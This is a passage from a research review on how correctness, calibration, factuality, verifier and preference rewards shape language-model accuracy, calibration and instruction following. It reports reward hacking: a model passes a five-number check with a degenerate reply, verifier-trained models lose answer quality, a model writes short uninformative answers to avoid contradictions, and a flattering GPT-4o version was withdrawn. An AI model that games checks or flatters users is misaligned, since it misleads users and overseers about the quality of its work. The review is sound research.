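They argue that the reward leads to certainty, because a policy earns the most by always giving a single correct answer. This slightly overstates the case. Any mixture of correct answers earns just as much, so the reward doesn't require certainty about one answer. It also doesn't discourage certainty about a wrong answer.

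Another experiment had the opposite result. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, once with a reward for correctness alone and once with a reward that also depended on the model's stated confidence. They used a smoothed version of the calibration error.

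| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 calibration error | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 0.330 | 46.6% | 0.450 |
| Correctness reward | 70.5% | 0.223 | 60.8% | 0.301 |
| Correctness and confidence | 75.5% | 0.032 | 62.1% | 0.077 |

Even the plain correctness reward improved calibration here. Calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, by 0.107 and 0.115 respectively on the 2024 test and by 0.149 and 0.142 on the 2025 test. This would happen if the model's confidence stayed the same while it got more answers right. In Ma and colleagues' run, confidence apparently rose faster than accuracy. A correctness reward can therefore improve or damage calibration, depending on whether accuracy or confidence rises faster, and it does not directly train the model to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong.

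### Rewarding honest uncertainty

The reward in the last row of the table does teach this. The model states a confidence *p* with its answer and receives

*r* = 2*pv* − *p*²

where *v* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is *q*² − (*p* − *q*)². The model earns the most by stating its true chance, and earns more still by becoming more accurate. With a 30% chance of being right, an honest statement of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while a claim of 0.9 loses 0.27.

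Wu and colleagues had first tried a more obvious method, which failed. They told the model how confident it had to be before answering, and increased the penalty for mistakes as that threshold rose. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one lost 3 and "I don't know" scored 0, so answering had a better expected score than declining only if the chance of being right was above 75%. The model mostly failed to adjust to the threshold. It declined too often even when mistakes carried no penalty, which lowered its accuracy.

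Ma and colleagues also tried two earlier methods of adding calibration to the correctness reward, but accuracy was lower than with plain GRPO. They got better results with two separate rewards, one applied only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the other only to the tokens that state the confidence. Qwen3-8B's average calibration error on five mathematics tests fell from 0.435 to 0.128, while its accuracy matched that of plain GRPO. Wu and colleagues' combined reward did not reduce accuracy on AIME, so the conflict between calibration and accuracy may depend on the method.

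The benefit partly carries over to facts. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, but its accuracy stayed at about 6% because training on mathematics had added no new facts. The model remained badly overconfident. If it had withheld every answer with confidence below 50%, it would have answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 54% of the questions, compared with about 94% if it had withheld every answer.

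*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) used an earlier reward of this kind for longer texts. It reports that models trained by reinforcement learning to express suitable confidence were much better calibrated than models trained only for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate.

### Rewarding factual support

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (October 2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues presented a reward meant to reduce hallucinations in everyday answers. They took real user requests that call for facts and collected up to ten web pages for each. During training, a larger language model compares every new answer with the most relevant passages from those pages. The reward is 0 if that model finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" also earns 1.

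They used GRPO on the same prompts with two other rewards. One was an LLM judge's score for overall quality, the closest of the three to a preference reward. The other, VeriScore, was based on the share of claims in the answer that the web pages supported. For Qwen3-8B, the table shows the share of false claims in long answers (first column) and the share of short factual questions the model answered wrongly (second column).

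| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| LLM judge's quality mark | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training for general quality slightly increased the false claims in long answers, while the check for contradictions cut them by 24 points. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. These results are weak evidence about RLHF, because the judge was a language model and no human comparisons went into the reward directly. The general-quality run also barely improved the AlpacaEval 2 score, so it may have been a poor example of preference training.

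A model rewarded for supported claims can raise its share of true claims by writing only safe generalities or adding facts that nobody asked for, and the fall on AlpacaEval 2 suggests that this made the answers less useful. The check for contradictions has a similar weakness, because a very short answer is unlikely to contradict anything. When Chen and colleagues used too small a KL penalty, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. A false claim also passes the check if none of the web pages mentions the subject.

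With a suitable penalty, most of what the model left out was wrong. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% of all questions to 27%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

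When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy on PopQA was almost the same before and after training (20.2% and 20.6%). Training had made the model better at identifying questions it couldn't answer correctly, but had not taught it more facts.

### Which kind of accuracy each reward improves

For problems with a checkable answer, a verifier rewards accuracy most directly. A preference model can do nearly as well if it recognises correct work, but any mistake it can't detect carries over to the model it trains. Preference training has a better record of reducing popular misconceptions and invented details, at least when labellers look for them. InstructGPT's gains don't show that human feedback was necessary, because nobody has compared it with a verifier-trained model from the same starting point.

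Neither reward reliably adds facts that a model never learned or teaches it when to answer "I don't know". Users who ask about obscure facts may benefit most from a model that declines to guess. Chen and colleagues' automatic check, which used no human comparisons of answers, produced the largest reductions in wrong answers to such questions.

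## Whether preference training makes answers fit the context

If a patient and a cardiologist both ask a chatbot to explain atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, an accurate explanation that suits one may not suit the other. "Contextually appropriate" covers several qualities, and researchers test them in different ways.

| Part of fit | What it could mean for the patient | Usual test |
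|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | The answer stays under 150 words, as requested | A program |
| Unstated needs | It mentions when to call an ambulance, although the patient didn't ask | A judge who knows the hidden need |
| Tone and length | It is calm, plain and short enough to take in | People or an LLM judge |
| Earlier turns | It allows for the blood thinner the patient mentioned three messages ago | A program for fixed rules, otherwise a judge |
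| Personal and cultural differences | It suits this patient's wishes, such as whether to involve the family | The patient's own choices |

A verifier can handle the first row and part of the fourth. A program can count the words in an answer, but it can't determine whether 150 words is a good length for someone who has just had bad news. A readability formula could reward short sentences, but it would also reward "You might have a stroke", even if that wording would frighten the reader. A person, a preference model or a language model has to judge the other qualities.

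### Instructions that a program can check

Training with verifiers teaches models to follow precise instructions better than preference training does. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* introduced IFBench, a harder test than IFEval, with 58 new constraints such as writing two statements for every question in the answer. The researchers took a version of Tülu 3 8B already trained on preferences with DPO, then trained it with GRPO on other checkable constraints.

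| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Then DPO on preferences | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then a verifier for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same with a preference model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The verifier raised both instruction scores but erased more than half of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. For the model in the last row, an answer that passed the check earned an extra point if the preference model also scored it highly, and lost half a point if not. This bonus and penalty restored most of the AlpacaEval 2 score but lost most of the gain on IFBench.

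DPO improved instruction following here, but preference training doesn't do so reliably. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* reports IFBench scores before and after training six models against a preference model, each with and without reasoning. The average chat score rose by more than 14 points in all twelve runs, but the IFBench score changed by less than three points in every run and fell in seven.

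Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that even the strongest models can pass a check while ignoring the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a good explanation when given only a question. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This reply passes the check for five numbers, but LLM judges gave it 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the explanation.

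When the researchers trained four Qwen3 setups and Tülu 3 8B with a verifier, the average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Their remedy uses no preference model. Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the full prompt and another to the request without its constraints. The researchers calculate each answer's per-token probability given the request alone, and these two values set a range. During training, an answer that satisfies at least one constraint gets a small bonus if its probability, calculated the same way, falls inside the range. An answer above the range gets no bonus, because very predictable text is often just repetition.

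With this reward, the IFBench score rose to 34.6 and quality stayed at 4.6, so the model kept about two fifths of the gain without the drop in quality. Preferences still had some influence, because the Tülu model that set the range had been trained on preference data.

### Tone, earlier messages and unstated needs

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models follow instructions in simulated conversations of up to ten user messages. A program checks the rules in one set of 1,245 tasks. A second set of 1,471 tasks has criteria such as keeping the persona of a tour guide, and about 80% of those criteria needed an LLM judge.

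Of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the rules, satisfying all of them in 48.4% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the judged criteria. The two skills therefore seem partly separate, although Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the judged tasks and was one of the three judges. *LIFT* (2026) found that adding judged constraints hurt a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, more than adding checkable ones did.

In the conversations with checkable rules, models had more trouble following several rules at once than remembering them. Most models passed about a third as often with three rules to satisfy as with one. Models broke early rules no more often than recent ones, and conversations of ten messages were no harder than those of four.

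Training with a verifier can teach a model to apply rules across turns. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on multi-turn examples scored 90.2 on IFEval when the rules came in a later message, compared with 85.2 after single-turn training. The multi-turn model scored lower on single requests (81.5 against 89.1), but training on a mixture of both kinds of examples avoided most of that loss.

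Judgement seems to help even here. *VerIF* (2025) used programs to check the instructions they could and a language model to check the rest. The table shows the results of removing either part from the reward. Multi-IF spreads checkable instructions over three turns, and CFBench tests a broader range of constraints.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs and language model | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
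| Without programs | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Without language model | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Removing the language model did more harm on all three tests, including IFEval, where programs score every answer. But this model only checked whether an answer followed a stated instruction, a much narrower question than which answer people prefer.

Unstated needs are harder to test, because someone has to decide what the user wanted. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a person at a medical appointment who says "Turn on Do Not Disturb". Silencing every call follows the instruction but could block an emergency contact. In *AURA* (2026), a user who asks where a colleague is wants to know whether she is free. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) points out that a model can either infer the missing information or ask for it. The researchers trained a model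 to ask, using reinforcement learning that rewarded questions that drew out what the user had left unsaid. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) notes that the best models approach human level on some tests of implied meaning, while smaller ones often take requests literally.

These examples don't show whether preference training teaches models to fit answers to the context better than another reward would. There is good reason to expect it to help, since a rater can reward an answer for covering something the prompt left out. But the rater is usually not the person who asked, so a paid labeller has to guess from the same question the model was given what the patient is afraid of.

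### How far LLM judges agree with people

Most evidence about tone and length comes from LLM judges, which may reward the same features as the preference model. Developers train both on human comparisons, and often use one language model's judgments to train another. If the preference model and the judge both give higher scores to answers with headings and bullet points, a model trained with the preference model will score higher with the judge, whether or not the formatting helps readers.

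Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared the verdicts of five AI judges with human verdicts on 400 pairs of answers. The best combination of judge and method agreed with people 71.0% of the time, under strict scoring that counted a tie as wrong when the person had picked a winner. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose by 11.5 points, to 69.5%, when it had to reason through a list of criteria and compare the answers in both orders.

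People also disagree with each other, so *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human labels as a noisy target. The 71% figure is consistent with the 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard's rankings and Chatbot Arena's, because a ranking averages hundreds of verdicts per model. Averaging largely cancels random mistakes, but not mistakes that always favour the same kind of answer.

Soumik looked for such mistakes by giving the judges pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. In one set, one answer used markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text, and the other was plain prose. In another, one answer was padded to about 2.8 times the length of the other. The table shows the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share against it, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

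| Judge | Formatted answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people read 30 of the formatting pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the gap is large. The judges' bias is towards the kind of formatting that preference-trained models tend to produce.

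The order of the answers used to have a large effect on a judge's verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the two answers and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that changed when they asked again without swapping. Swapping changed an extra 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026. Soumik found almost no order effect even in GPT-4o, probably because that test used the easy case of two identical answers and allowed a tie.

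The newer judges also rate padded answers lower, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rated them higher. But they still often changed their verdicts when Lukassen and colleagues gave them versions of good mathematics and science answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Those changes may be reasonable, because an angry solution to an equation is odd and perhaps less clear, but they are a bad sign for judging an answer to a frightened patient, where tone is part of the quality. Lukassen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to questions such as whether an explanation helps a lay reader.

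Scores also depend on the judge. In Xu and colleagues' tests, switching judges moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the models' ranking. Tu and colleagues warn that small changes, such as reordering the options, can shift results by as much as the improvements that papers report.

### What survives a correction for length and style

Benchmarks correct for length by estimating how much it influences the judge. A simple version adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

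P(judge prefers the first answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*q* + *w* × *d*)))

Here *q* is the difference in quality, *d* is the difference in length, and *w* is the weight the judge seems to give to length, estimated from many verdicts. Setting *d* to 0 gives the corrected win rate. If *q* is 0.2 and length adds 0.5, the first answer wins 67% of the time before the correction and 55% after. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length roughly this way. Arena-Hard's style control also includes markdown features.

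Yin and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 scores with and without the correction. The table shows by how many points the model trained with the preference model led.

| Training prompts | Lead before correction | Lead after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics for both rewards | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Multi-domain questions for both rewards | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| Chat for the preference model, mathematics for the verifier | 38.0 | 31.3 |

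After controlling for answer length, the preference-trained model keeps three quarters of its lead on multi-domain questions. Its lead on mathematics grows, because it wrote shorter answers there. On Arena-Hard, controlling for style reduces the gap between the chat run and the mathematics run only from 15.2 points to 14.2. These results are much better than those of Singhal and colleagues' early experiments, where longer answers accounted for nearly all of the rise in preference score on general questions.

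Changing the judge mattered more than correcting for style. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat run's lead over the mathematics run on AlpacaEval 2 more than halved, partly because Gemini gave every run a low score, which left less room for a gap. The ratio of the chat run's odds of winning to the mathematics run's fell less, from 3.7 with the first judge to 2.9 with Gemini. On Arena-Hard, the lead fell from 15.2 points to 7.7 and the odds ratio from 2.1 to 1.4, so a good part of the advantage on that benchmark seems specific to the first judge.

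These corrections can also remove too much or too little. They treat all extra words alike, whether padding or the stroke warning the patient needed. They also leave every bias they don't target, including any bias about tone.

### What users' own votes add

Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, so they know what they needed, which labellers and LLM judges don't. DeepSeek-R1 tied for first place there after corrections for length and formatting, which is good evidence that its answers suited the people who asked. It is weaker evidence that the preference reward helped, because that reward was only one part of R1's training.

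Someone may vote for a reassuring answer and later find that the advice was bad. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew shows the risk of training on quick approval. A single vote also can't show whether a model will still suit that person after weeks of use.

### Whether the answers become more alike

A model that always gives the best-liked kind of answer will give similar answers to everyone. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) summarises studies in which preference training reduced variety in wording, sentence structure, meaning and ideas compared with supervised fine-tuning. This matters little to a patient who wants one clear explanation, but it is a problem for someone who asks for ten story ideas.

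In theory a verifier should do less harm to variety, because it doesn't change the relative probabilities of correct answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) makes this point but notes that experiments keep finding a loss of variety. Sampling is a likely cause. If the model uses a correct method 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight answers won't include it, and training on those groups can reinforce only other methods.

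*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in a model's answers to continued training on problems it can already solve. This training adds no new ability and concentrates the model's answers on the approach it already favors. When the researchers trained only on problems where none of the model's sampled answers was correct, the model solved more hard problems in 256 attempts than the base model did. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the loss of variety spreads even to questions the model has not yet solved.

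Yin and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems, which allows a direct comparison of the two rewards. The base model solved 30 of the problems at least once. After training on mathematics, the total was 35 with either reward. After training on multi-domain questions, it was 38 with the verifier and 32 with the preference reward. Neither reward reduced the overall number of problems solved in these short runs. On the 2026 problems alone, the base model solved 11 of 30, more than the models from the mathematics run with a verifier (9) or the chat run (8), but a difference of two or three problems could be chance.

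For open-ended requests, Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how much their wording overlapped, with a higher score meaning less variety. The starting model scored 23.7, the model trained with a preference model 23.9, and the one trained with their reference-based rule 24.0, so neither reward had a noticeable effect. But Alibaba had already trained the starting model as an assistant, so much of the loss of variety could have happened earlier, and word overlap is a poor measure of how similar the ideas are.

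### Fitting the answer to one person

Standard RLHF combines all raters' preferences into one score, which tends to favour the majority's taste when groups disagree, so researchers have tried to learn each group's preferences separately. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) trained a preference model for each group of raters and found that these models matched their own groups better. The test covered only choices people had already made, and the researchers did not check whether a language model trained on the separate scores would write better answers for each group.

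Predicting one individual's choice is harder. *Personalized RewardBench* pairs answers of equal general quality that differ only in how well they meet one user's needs, so a preference model can't succeed by spotting mistakes. That helps explain why even the best model scored below 76%. Culture may add to the difficulty. In *Beyond Correctness*, the best preference model for creative writing did worse in Chinese than in English, although the prompts also differed.

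Many personal preference models assume that a few shared dimensions, such as plain versus technical or brief versus thorough, can describe everyone's taste. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) concludes that this works only if the training data includes users who differ along those dimensions. If no rater wanted technical detail, the model can't learn that a cardiologist does. Anonymous data also makes individual preferences harder to learn, because it doesn't show which choices came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tries to recover those preferences from anonymous data and adapt the model to each new user.

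A developer who has a personalized preference model doesn't need to train a separate language model for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists cheaper options, such as storing a small set of extra parameters for each user. The simplest is to generate several answers with one shared model and show the one that scores highest for that user. This works badly if earlier training has made the answers alike, because it can only choose among them.
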